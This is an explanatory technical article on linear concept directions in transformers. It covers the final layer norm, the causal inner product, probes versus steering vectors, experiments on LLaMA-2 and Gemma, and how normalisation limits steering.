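# Linear concept structure in the intermediate layers of transformers: the final layer norm, the later layers and the logit lens

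## How a transformer turns a hidden state into a next-token prediction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a neural network stores a concept, such as the language of a text or the sex of a person in it, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. It grew out of work on word vectors, where researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" runs roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Today it mostly concerns transformers, the networks behind current large language models. Where the hypothesis holds, simple vector arithmetic can detect or change a concept inside a model, and many methods for interpreting and steering models depend on this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers that used the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

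The best-developed theory of concept directions covers only the vector that the output matrix multiplies at the end of the network, but much of the practical work on detecting and steering concepts uses earlier layers. The path from text to prediction shows why this difference matters.

### From text to the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, including "queen", while "princess" is split into "prin" and "cess". The model has a learned vector of d numbers for each token, where d is 4,096 in this version of LLaMA-2.

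The model looks up the vector of each token in the text and then revises it layer by layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream: at each token position the model keeps one vector, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. With h_0 for the token's own vector and h_l for its value after layer l, the rule is

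h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

and after all L layers the vector is a running sum:

h_L = h_0 + block_1(h_0) + block_2(h_1) + … + block_L(h_(L−1))

Although the notation doesn't show it, a block's output at one position also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. This is because each block contains an attention step, the part of the network that moves information between positions. For the current position, each attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, applies a learned matrix to the vectors there, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The other part of a block is the MLP, or feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

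Most current language models are pre-norm decoders. "Decoder" here means that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. "Pre-norm" means that a normalisation step comes before attention and again before the MLP. Written out, with m_l for the value halfway through, a layer computes

m_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l(norm(h_(l−1)))

h_l = m_l + MLP_l(norm(m_l))

so that block_l stands for the attention output and the MLP output together. The norm acts only on the copy that goes into attention or the MLP. The stream itself passes through unnormalised.

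*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that the running sum does not make the network linear in any useful sense. The final vector is a sum of the block outputs, but each output is a nonlinear function of the stream before it, so a vector added at one layer also changes the later terms of the sum. The note points out that even a network without residual connections has activations that are linear in its layer outputs in this trivial sense.

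### Layer norm and RMSNorm

Layer norm goes back to Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. It takes a vector h, subtracts the mean μ of its d entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain g and adds a learned bias b:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain and bias are fixed after training, but the model computes μ and σ separately for each vector. Implementations also add a small constant under the square root in the denominator to keep the division stable; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶.

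RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement, leaves out the subtraction of the mean. It divides by the root mean square, that is, the square root of the average squared entry:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

With every gain set to 1 and the bias to 0, layer norm turns the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) into roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), since the vector's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is about 2.24. RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53), since its root mean square is about 4.58. Doubling the vector to (2, 6, 10, 14) changes neither result, because the divisor doubles too. When a vector's entries average to zero, the two norms agree apart from the learned bias.

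Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that layer norm helps training because its output does not depend on the length of the input vector, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. In their experiments, RMSNorm matched layer norm in quality and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. However, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) notes that without centring, the mean can drift, which can make the range of the outputs less stable. LLaMA-2 and many later models nevertheless use RMSNorm.

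The original transformer applied the norm after each addition to the stream, an arrangement now known as post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models have large gradients near the output when training starts, and so need a warm-up period with a very small learning rate. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser scored only 8.45 on BLEU (a standard measure of translation quality) without the warm-up, and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without any warm-up.

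In a pre-norm transformer, nothing normalises the stream itself, so its size at the end is unconstrained. Designers therefore add one more norm after the last layer. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) gives its purpose as controlling the magnitude of the final outputs. A post-norm model does not need this extra norm, because its last layer already ends in one. The stream's last value thus differs from the vector that is multiplied by the output matrix because of a choice engineers made to stabilise training. This difference causes the first difficulty for a theory of concept directions.

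Recent models keep this layout. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters, built so that others can audit its training. The model uses pre-norm placement and a final RMSNorm before the output matrix. It also has a less common feature, an RMSNorm on the token vectors before the first layer. All the models in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) follow the design of Meta's Llama family and use the same final steps.

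### The output matrix and the softmax

The final norm turns the last value of the stream into the final representation, λ:

λ = norm(h_L)

The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token y is its unembedding vector, γ(y). (Several papers on normalisation use the letter γ for the gain instead, which is a different object.) The dot product λ · γ(y) is the token's logit, a raw score, to which some models add a bias. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. For a context x,

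P(y | x) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write the logarithm of that denominator as A(λ), and this makes the central fact easy to see. For any two tokens a and b,

log P(a | x) = λ · γ(a) − A(λ)

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = λ · (γ(a) − γ(b))

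A(λ) cancels in the second line, so the log-odds of two tokens are an exactly linear function of λ. The coefficient vector is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. An output bias, if there is one, only adds a constant. This linearity follows from the form of the softmax, regardless of what the model has learned.

Unlike log-odds, probabilities do not change linearly with λ, because their formula keeps the nonlinear term A(λ). If the vocabulary held only two tokens, raising the log-odds in equal steps from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 would raise the probability of the favoured token from 50 per cent to about 73, 88 and 95, so each step would add less than the one before. With a full vocabulary, moving λ to favour "queen" over "king" always raises the log-odds of that pair, but the probability of "queen" can fall if the same movement favours some third word even more.

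The linearity also holds only for pairs of single tokens. The odds of all French words against all English words are a ratio of two sums of exponentials, and the logarithm of such a ratio is generally not linear in λ. This is why the theory for the last layer uses pairs such as "king" and "queen", and why it matters that "princess" is two tokens.

### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

People say "the model represents this concept linearly" to make at least three different claims, which Park, Choe and Veitch call subspace, measurement and intervention.

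The subspace claim holds for a concept if the differences between the vectors of counterfactual pairs all point along one common direction. Counterfactual pairs differ only in the concept of interest, as with "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", or "actor" and "actress". At the output end of a transformer, the claim can apply to unembedding vectors, as in γ("queen") − γ("king"), or to the final representations of two contexts, such as "He is the" and "She is the". Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the answer can depend heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on analogy questions of this type and less than 30 per cent on a larger set.

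Measurement means that a linear probe can recover the concept. A probe is a vector w, usually with an added constant, fitted to labelled examples so that its dot product with a representation predicts the label. Lee and colleagues propose a strict version: for a given model, layer, concept and data distribution, there must be a linear map whose average error stays below a stated tolerance. All of these must be specified because a probe that works at one layer or on one data set may fail on another. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the French texts in the training sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect whether a text is about men.

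The intervention claim holds if adding a fixed vector v, the steering vector, to the representation changes the intended concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone. For example, adding the vector for female should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without altering the odds of "King" over "king", which differ only in capitalisation. A vector that produces "queen" by disturbing the whole prediction does not meet this condition.

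Confirming one of these claims does not guarantee that another is true. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a concept is recoverable from a vector, but only an intervention tests whether the rest of the network uses the concept when producing an output.

Probes and steering vectors are also different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show this by changing coordinates. If every representation h becomes Ah, for some invertible matrix A, then a steering vector v, as a difference between two representations, becomes Av. A probe w has to become A^(−T)w (the inverse transpose of A, times w) to give the same readings as before. If A makes one coordinate ten times larger, for example, the steering vector's entry there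 grows tenfold while the probe's shrinks to a tenth, so a vector and a probe that were equal in the old coordinates no longer are. Converting one kind of object into the other requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

The distinction between a vector and its direction is easy to overlook in practice. Yao and colleagues cite the work of Arditi and colleagues on refusal in chat models, which derives a vector from the difference between two average activations and uses it in two ways. The vector's length affects the result when the researchers add it to activations, but only its direction matters when they remove the component of the activations along it. Both interventions work, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

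### The question for earlier layers

All three claims have exact meanings at λ, and Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable inner product connects them. Their proofs start from the softmax formula, which takes the dot product of λ itself with each unembedding vector. The researchers state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing the results as if they applied there.

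One can still compute differences between values of h_l, fit a probe to them or add a vector to them. But the formula that connects these operations to the log-odds of the next token is missing, because the remaining layers and the final norm come between h_l and the output. It is then unclear which of the three senses apply to h_l, and under what conditions. A direction might hold only for a particular data set, or only for small changes around a particular context, or it might require a different way of measuring angles.

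The difficulty arises even before going back through any layers, because h_L and λ are already different vectors. Descriptions of the architecture often omit this difference. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, multiply h_L directly by the output matrix when they break the logits down into contributions from each part of the network. But doubling the length of λ doubles every log-odds, apart from any output bias, and so changes a preference of 73 to 27 between two tokens to 88 to 12. The prediction doesn't change when h_L doubles in length, because the final norm divides the factor out.

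## Why concept directions are well defined at the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch use the softmax formula to derive a probe and a steering vector for the same concept, then look for the inner product that converts one into the other.

### Concepts as pairs of words

In their theory, a concept is anything about the next word that can change while the rest stays the same. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that depends on the context and influences the output. W has two values, 0 and 1, and an order, so male→female and female→male are opposites. Counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen" serve as examples. The researchers assume that the output word determines the value of W, so "king" always means male.

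Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Sex and language are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen" and the French "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not separable, since an output cannot be in French and Russian at once.

### A direction for reading a concept

Suppose that, for every counterfactual pair of a concept W, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of one vector, u_W. Park, Choe and Veitch call this vector the unembedding representation of W. The multiple may vary from pair to pair but its sign may not, so the step from "king" to "queen" must not point the opposite way from the step from "man" to "woman". Putting this into the formula for log-odds gives, for a pair of words y0 and y1,

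log [P(y1 | x) / P(y0 | x)] = λ · (γ(y1) − γ(y0)) = α λ · u_W

where α is a positive number that belongs to the pair. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the dot product of λ with u_W settles the odds between them, and the same vector does this for "roi" and "reine". In other words, u_W acts as a probe. Since it comes from pairs of words, it cannot absorb accidental correlations from a set of labelled texts, and the researchers suggest viewing it as an ideal probe.

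### A direction for changing a concept

The other kind of vector comes from contexts. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should lead to predictions that differ in sex but agree on every causally separable concept. If the difference between the λ vectors of every such pair of contexts is a positive multiple of one vector v_W, then v_W is the embedding representation of W. ("Embedding" here means the vector of a whole context, λ, rather than the token vector at the start of the network.)

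The log-odds formula shows what v_W must look like. A change in λ leaves the odds of English against French words alone only if its dot product with the probe direction for language is zero. For every concept Z that is causally separable from W, therefore,

v_W · u_W > 0 and v_W · u_Z = 0

Adding c times v_W to λ then adds αc (v_W · u_W) to the log-odds of a pair that differs in W, and this amount grows with c. It adds αc (v_W · u_Z), which is zero for any c, to the log-odds of a pair that differs only in Z. This theorem makes v_W a steering direction.

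The theorem covers only the odds within pairs. The total probability of "king" and "queen" together may still change, and so may the probability of a word with no counterpart, such as "friend". To limit such changes, Park, Nief and colleagues later developed a geometry that depends on the current prediction. The theorem also assumes that λ can move anywhere, although the final norm confines it to a surface.

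Both results assume that u_W and v_W exist, which experiments must test. The two conditions above determine v_W uniquely only if there are enough separable concepts for their probe directions, together with u_W, to span the whole space. In LLaMA-2 this would take 4,095 other concepts.

### An example with four words

A made-up model with two dimensions shows how the two kinds of direction can differ. Let its vocabulary consist of four words with these unembedding vectors:

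king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 2), reine (2, 2)

The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 2) for both sexes. Both concepts therefore have exact probe directions, which meet at an angle of about 63 degrees.

To make the output more female without changing its language, we can add (2, −1) to λ. This steering direction works because it has a zero dot product with (1, 2), the difference between "roi" and "king". Adding the probe direction (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also makes French output more likely. It raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by the same amount, because (1, 0) · (1, 2) = 1. For language, the steering direction is (0, 1).

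| Added to λ | queen over king | reine over roi | roi over king | reine over queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (2, −1) | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

If the two probe directions had been at right angles, each would also have been the steering direction for its concept. What do the angles between concepts mean, and does a model have to have any particular ones?

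### Why training does not fix the angles

Take any invertible matrix A and any vector b, and change the model as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + b

λ → A^(−T)λ

The two matrices cancel in the dot product of λ with each unembedding vector. The vector b adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The changed model therefore makes the same predictions as the original. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either version.

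In the four-word model, let A turn each unembedding vector (x, y) into (x − y/2, y/2). "King" and "queen" stay fixed, "roi" moves to (0, 1) and "reine" to (1, 1), so the parallelogram becomes a square and the angle between the concepts grows from 63 to 90 degrees. The matching change turns each λ = (a, b) into (a, a + 2b). The steering direction (2, −1) becomes (2, 0) and is now parallel to the probe direction (1, 0).

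The transformation changes angles and lengths but keeps parallel steps parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a general theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that produce the same distribution or in none. A model's predictions can therefore determine whether a concept direction exists, even though they don't determine the angle between two such directions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

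### The causal inner product

To give angles a meaning, Park, Choe and Veitch add a principle of their own: causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product. It has the form ⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀMu′ for some symmetric, positive definite matrix M, so the requirement is

u_Zᵀ M u_W = 0

for all separable W and Z. But this means that the vector M u_W has a zero dot product with every u_Z, while its dot product with u_W is positive. These are the two conditions on a steering direction, and so, up to length,

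v_W = M u_W

The matrix that makes separable concepts orthogonal also converts probe directions into steering directions. In the four-word model, this matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). It turns the probe direction (1, 0) into the steering direction (2, −1), and the probe direction (1, 2) into the steering direction (0, 1).

For a real model, one could look for M by measuring the probe directions of thousands of concepts, but the researchers consider this infeasible. They rely instead on an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a word uniformly at random and reveals that it is French, this should give almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In formal terms, v_W · γ and v_Z · γ are independent for a randomly drawn unembedding vector γ, although the proof needs only that they are uncorrelated. With v_W = M u_W this becomes

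0 = Cov(u_Wᵀ M γ, u_Zᵀ M γ) = u_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M u_Z

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If M is the inverse of this matrix, M Cov(γ) M reduces to M and the condition turns back into the orthogonality requirement. The estimate is therefore

M = Cov(γ)^(−1) and v_W = Cov(γ)^(−1) u_W

This solution isn't unique. Even with a full set of mutually separable concepts, d numbers remain free (4,096 in LLaMA-2), and the researchers have no principle for choosing them, so they take the simplest option. For the concepts in such a set, these numbers affect lengths but not steering directions, since Cov(γ)^(−1) u_W points the same way whatever their values.

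The four-word model meets the assumption exactly, because each language has one male and one female word. Its inverse covariance matrix is twice the M above. Without "reine", every French word in the vocabulary would be male, and the steering direction for sex would wrongly be estimated as (4, −1), which raises "queen" over "king" by 4 but also "roi" over "king" by 2. The assumption is about the list of words in the vocabulary rather than running text, where such imbalances are common.

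Setting A to the square root of M puts the whole model in coordinates where the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. In these coordinates, each concept has one direction for both probing and steering. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this shared space to develop a theory of how concepts combine.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word relations, and included verb forms, plurals, male→female and country→capital. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was common word→rarer synonym. Every word had to be a single token, which left between 4 and 63 word pairs for each concept, with 11 for male→female.

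The researchers tested whether the pairs share a direction by averaging the differences of all pairs but one and projecting the remaining difference onto that average. They compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the common direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

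They then computed the estimated causal inner product between every two concepts and plotted the results as a heatmap. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones were mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs, which are not separable from each other. Capitalisation also overlapped with the language pairs, except for French→Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns. They also confirmed that v_W · γ and v_Z · γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary for a separable pair, but this adds no independent evidence, because with this choice of M the correlation equals the heatmap entry.

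The probe directions also worked on real text. The dot product of λ with the French→Spanish direction separated random French Wikipedia passages from random Spanish ones, even though none of them were used to compute the direction. The male→female direction did not separate them.

To test steering, the researchers used 15 prompts after which LLaMA-2 would predict "king". They converted the probe directions with the inverse covariance and added the resulting vectors to λ at strengths between 0 and 0.4. The male→female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" nearly unchanged. The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" and left those of "queen" over "king" nearly unchanged, while the French→Spanish vector affected neither. Because log-odds are linear in λ, a given vector shifts them by the same amount after every prompt,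 so the 15 prompts are not 15 independent tests. The experiment shows that the directions calculated from the output matrix have the right dot products with these particular words.

The full list of likely next words depends on the prompt. After "Long live the", the most likely word was "king" without steering, "Queen" at a steering strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 upwards. At 0.4 the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at a strength of 0.2 was "her", which is female but ungrammatical there. The theorem allows this because its guarantee covers only the odds within pairs.

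The choice of inner product mattered less in LLaMA-2 than the theory might suggest. Most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised the researchers. The causal inner product still did better. For example, it removed large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary dot product did not. The researchers suggest that the dot product may have failed because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

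### Why training would produce linear structure

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why concept directions appear. They studied a simplified setting in which every next word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and every context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves sex open. A model with a softmax output learns the probabilities of the next words in each context.

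They found two ways that linear structure can arise. The first depends on the log-odds between the male and female versions of a word. Suppose the model has learned that, in each context that leaves sex open, these log-odds are the same for every such pair of words. Then γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") must have equal dot products with the λ of each of those contexts, so their projections onto the span of these λ vectors are identical. Equal log-odds across words is a strong condition, which holds, for example, when all concepts are statistically independent.

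The other route relies on gradient descent and does not require matching odds. When a context fixes the sex as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, by making a logit difference ever larger. Learning to do this resembles training a classifier to separate two groups of points, and gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates them with the widest margin. The classification problem is the same for every male–female pair, so the pairs' unembedding differences converge to the same direction. Under further conditions on the starting values, these differences also align with the differences between contexts.

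These proofs cover a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, where small models learned all the conditional probabilities, the differences for a single concept had an average cosine similarity above 0.97, both for words and for contexts. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues computed the average difference between the λ vectors of matching French and Spanish passages. This average difference aligned better with related word concepts than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

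If the representations of contexts and words were perfectly aligned, each probe direction would also be its own steering direction, and the ordinary dot product would be enough. Partial alignment could explain why the dot product works fairly well in LLaMA-2. Training tends to produce this alignment but does not require it, because the predictions alone do not determine the angles.

### Categories and hierarchies

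Many concepts have no natural opposite. No word is the exact non-animal counterpart of "dog", for example. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. It describes a feature such as "is an animal" by the set of all tokens that have it. Under its stricter definition, adding the animal steering vector must make animals more likely without changing the odds of mammals against birds, or of any other contrast within the category.

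They proved that, given a suitable origin for the unembedding vectors, a vector can do this only if every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same dot product with it and every other word has a dot product of zero. They expect the dot products in trained models to cluster around these two values rather than match them exactly. The common value for animals also gives the vector a length, which the earlier concept directions did not have. Vectors with lengths can be subtracted, so the contrast mammal→bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A category with several values becomes a shape with one corner for each value, such as a tetrahedron for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish.

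Hierarchy then appears as orthogonality. "Dog" and "parrot" have equal dot products with the animal vector, so the difference between them is orthogonal to it. The mammal vector minus the bird vector is also orthogonal to the animal vector, and so is the mammal vector minus the animal vector.

The researchers tested this on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and got largely similar results on LLaMA-3-8B. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words, and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0.

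Steering worked well on average. The plant→animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the log-odds still changed noticeably for many individual pairs.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy differently, deriving a similar structure from how often words appear near one another in text. The main axes of variation separate the broad branches of the WordNet tree first and then the finer ones, in both older word vectors and language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

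### The objection from random vectors

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Whitening, which multiplies vectors by the square root of the inverse covariance, removes correlations between the coordinates and strengthens this effect. Golechha and Schoots (2024) argued in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality in the hierarchy paper might therefore mean very little.

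They ran the paper's code on categories of emotions and on five categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The nonsense categories produced similar plots and shapes to the animals. Words for joy centred on zero along the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found that even a random, untrained output matrix gave similar plots.

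Their theoretical argument begins with a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy will satisfy the theorem. Suppose the letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". Let the vector for blegg be the average of the three letter vectors, and the vector for lant be the vector for a. If the letter vectors have length 1, the dot product of blegg with lant minus blegg is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal, but the cosine between two random vectors in that space has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. An observed cosine near zero is therefore evidence of structure only if it is clearly closer to zero than that.

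Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, agreed in the comments that the original experiments lacked baselines. He pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, while the cosine between the sadness vector and the sadness-minus-joy vector was 0.68. The revised paper added two controls.

One of these replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (child minus parent) far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors would fail the test too. If two unrelated vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector subtracted. A pair passes only if the child's vector contains the parent's, which happened in the blegg example simply because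 the lants were among the bleggs.

Shuffling the unembedding vectors destroys their meaning but keeps the smaller sets of words inside the larger ones, and the shuffled vectors still passed the test. In the other control, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so that the child's words no longer all belonged to the parent's sample. The result for the shuffled vectors then dropped to about −0.2, while the result for the real ones stayed near zero. This is the best evidence that the hierarchy in the output matrix reflects meaning.

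The objection weakens some of the other evidence. The near-zero entries in the LLaMA-2 heatmap are roughly what unrelated directions would give after whitening, and the shapes formed by categories prove little on their own. But the objection does not affect the softmax formula or the theorems that follow from it. It also does not explain why held-out word pairs share a direction when random pairs do not, or why held-out members of a WordNet category score close to 1, since random vectors would show neither pattern.

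Golechha and colleagues also question the definition of a concept. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but they are also different chess pieces and playing cards, so a pair doesn't necessarily isolate a single concept. Truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious single-token pairs.

### The limit at the last layer

The covariance estimate uses the rows of the output matrix, which the model multiplies only with λ. Earlier values of the residual stream have no such set of vectors from which to define an inner product. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the work on hierarchies covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, which excludes even simple relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Park, Choe and Veitch leave to future work the question of how the causal inner product might extend to intermediate layers. The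 hierarchy paper states that whitening works only for the final layer and calls the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

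## What the final layer norm does to a linear direction

The final norm is the only operation between h_L, the last value of the residual stream, and λ. Its formula is short enough to work out exactly which parts of the last-layer theory still hold for h_L.

### Log-odds before the norm

With RMSNorm, λ equals g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where h is short for h_L. Putting this into the formula for log-odds gives, for two words y0 and y1,

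log [P(y1 | x) / P(y0 | x)] = (g ⊙ (γ(y1) − γ(y0))) · h / RMS(h)

The gain g has moved from h to the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which leaves the dot product unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues call this folding the norm's weights into the next linear layer. If all word pairs of a concept W share the probe direction u_W at λ, they also share a direction at h, because the same gain multiplies every pair:

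w_W = g ⊙ u_W

The numerator of the log-odds is linear in h and the divisor is always positive, so "queen" is more likely than "king" exactly when w_W · h is greater than zero. The boundary is the same hyperplane in every context. A linear probe on h can therefore identify without error which of the two words is more probable under the model.

The strength of the preference is not linear in h. RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d, so for a pair whose unembedding difference is α u_W, the log-odds are

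α √d ‖w_W‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between h and w_W. Only the angle matters, and the log-odds cannot exceed α √d ‖w_W‖, however long h is. The contexts in which "queen" gets at least 73 per cent of the pair's probability (log-odds of 1 or more) fill a cone around w_W instead of everything on one side of a plane. A linear probe that tries to predict the log-odds from h will be wrong to the extent that RMS(h) varies. It may not vary much in practice. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, cites earlier observations that the standard deviation of the stream is similar across texts. The exceptions are the first token of a text and the special tokens that mark a text's end, where it is much larger.

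RMS(h) divides every token's logit by the same number, so the numerators alone determine how the tokens rank. The divisor acts as a temperature, so a larger divisor makes the whole distribution flatter and a smaller one makes it sharper. For example, the distribution flattens when h grows longer along a direction that doesn't affect the numerators.

### Layer norm and its bias

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the subtraction of the mean in layer norm as a projection onto the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. A projection is linear, so it can move to the probe direction just as the gain did. If w̄_W is w_W minus the mean of its own entries, the log-odds of a pair are

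α [ w̄_W · h / σ(h) + u_W · b ]

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the entries of h.

The last term comes from the norm's learned bias b and does not depend on h, so the ranking of the tokens can depend on σ(h). Suppose that w̄_W · h is 2, u_W · b is −0.5 and α is 1. When σ(h) is 1, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If h gains length in an unrelated direction and σ(h) rises to 8, the log-odds fall to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and "king" becomes more likely. The boundary between the words is no longer a hyperplane, unless u_W · b is zero. But all pairs of the concept still switch at the same point, because α multiplies both terms.

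As σ(h) grows while the numerators stay fixed, the prediction approaches what the bias alone would give. GPT-2's final layer norm has this bias, but LLaMA-2's RMSNorm does not. An output bias has the same effect and can also differ from pair to pair.

### Steering before the norm

At λ, adding a multiple of the steering direction v_W raises the log-odds of W in equal steps and leaves the odds of causally separable concepts alone. The matching direction at h is v_W divided entry by entry by the gain, written v_W / g. It has the right dot products with the probe directions at h, since the gain cancels:

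w_W · (v_W / g) = u_W · v_W > 0 and w_Z · (v_W / g) = u_Z · v_W = 0

for every separable concept Z. The numerators therefore behave just as the last-layer theorem requires, but the added vector also changes the divisor. After adding t times v_W / g, the log-odds of a pair with α = 1 are

for W: (w_W · h + t u_W · v_W) / RMS(h + t v_W / g)

for Z: w_Z · h / RMS(h + t v_W / g)

For large t, the numerator and the divisor in the first line grow at the same rate, so the log-odds level off. In the second line, only the divisor grows, so the log-odds shrink towards zero.

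For example, suppose the final layer norm is RMSNorm with d = 4 and every gain equal to 1, and let h be (3, 4, 0, 0). The length of h is 5 and its root mean square is 2.5, so λ is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Suppose also that the target concept's probe direction lies along the third axis and a separable concept's probe direction lies along the first. Under the ordinary dot product, these are also the concepts' steering directions.

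| Added along axis 3 | Length of h | Target log-odds | Off-target log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 13.00 | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 24.52 | 1.96 | 0.24 |

Doubling the length of the added vector from 12 to 24 barely changes the target log-odds, which have a limit of 2. The favoured word can therefore never get more than 88 per cent of its pair's combined probability, however strong the steering. The more likely of the two off-target words starts with 77 per cent of their combined probability and still has 61 per cent when the added vector has length 12.

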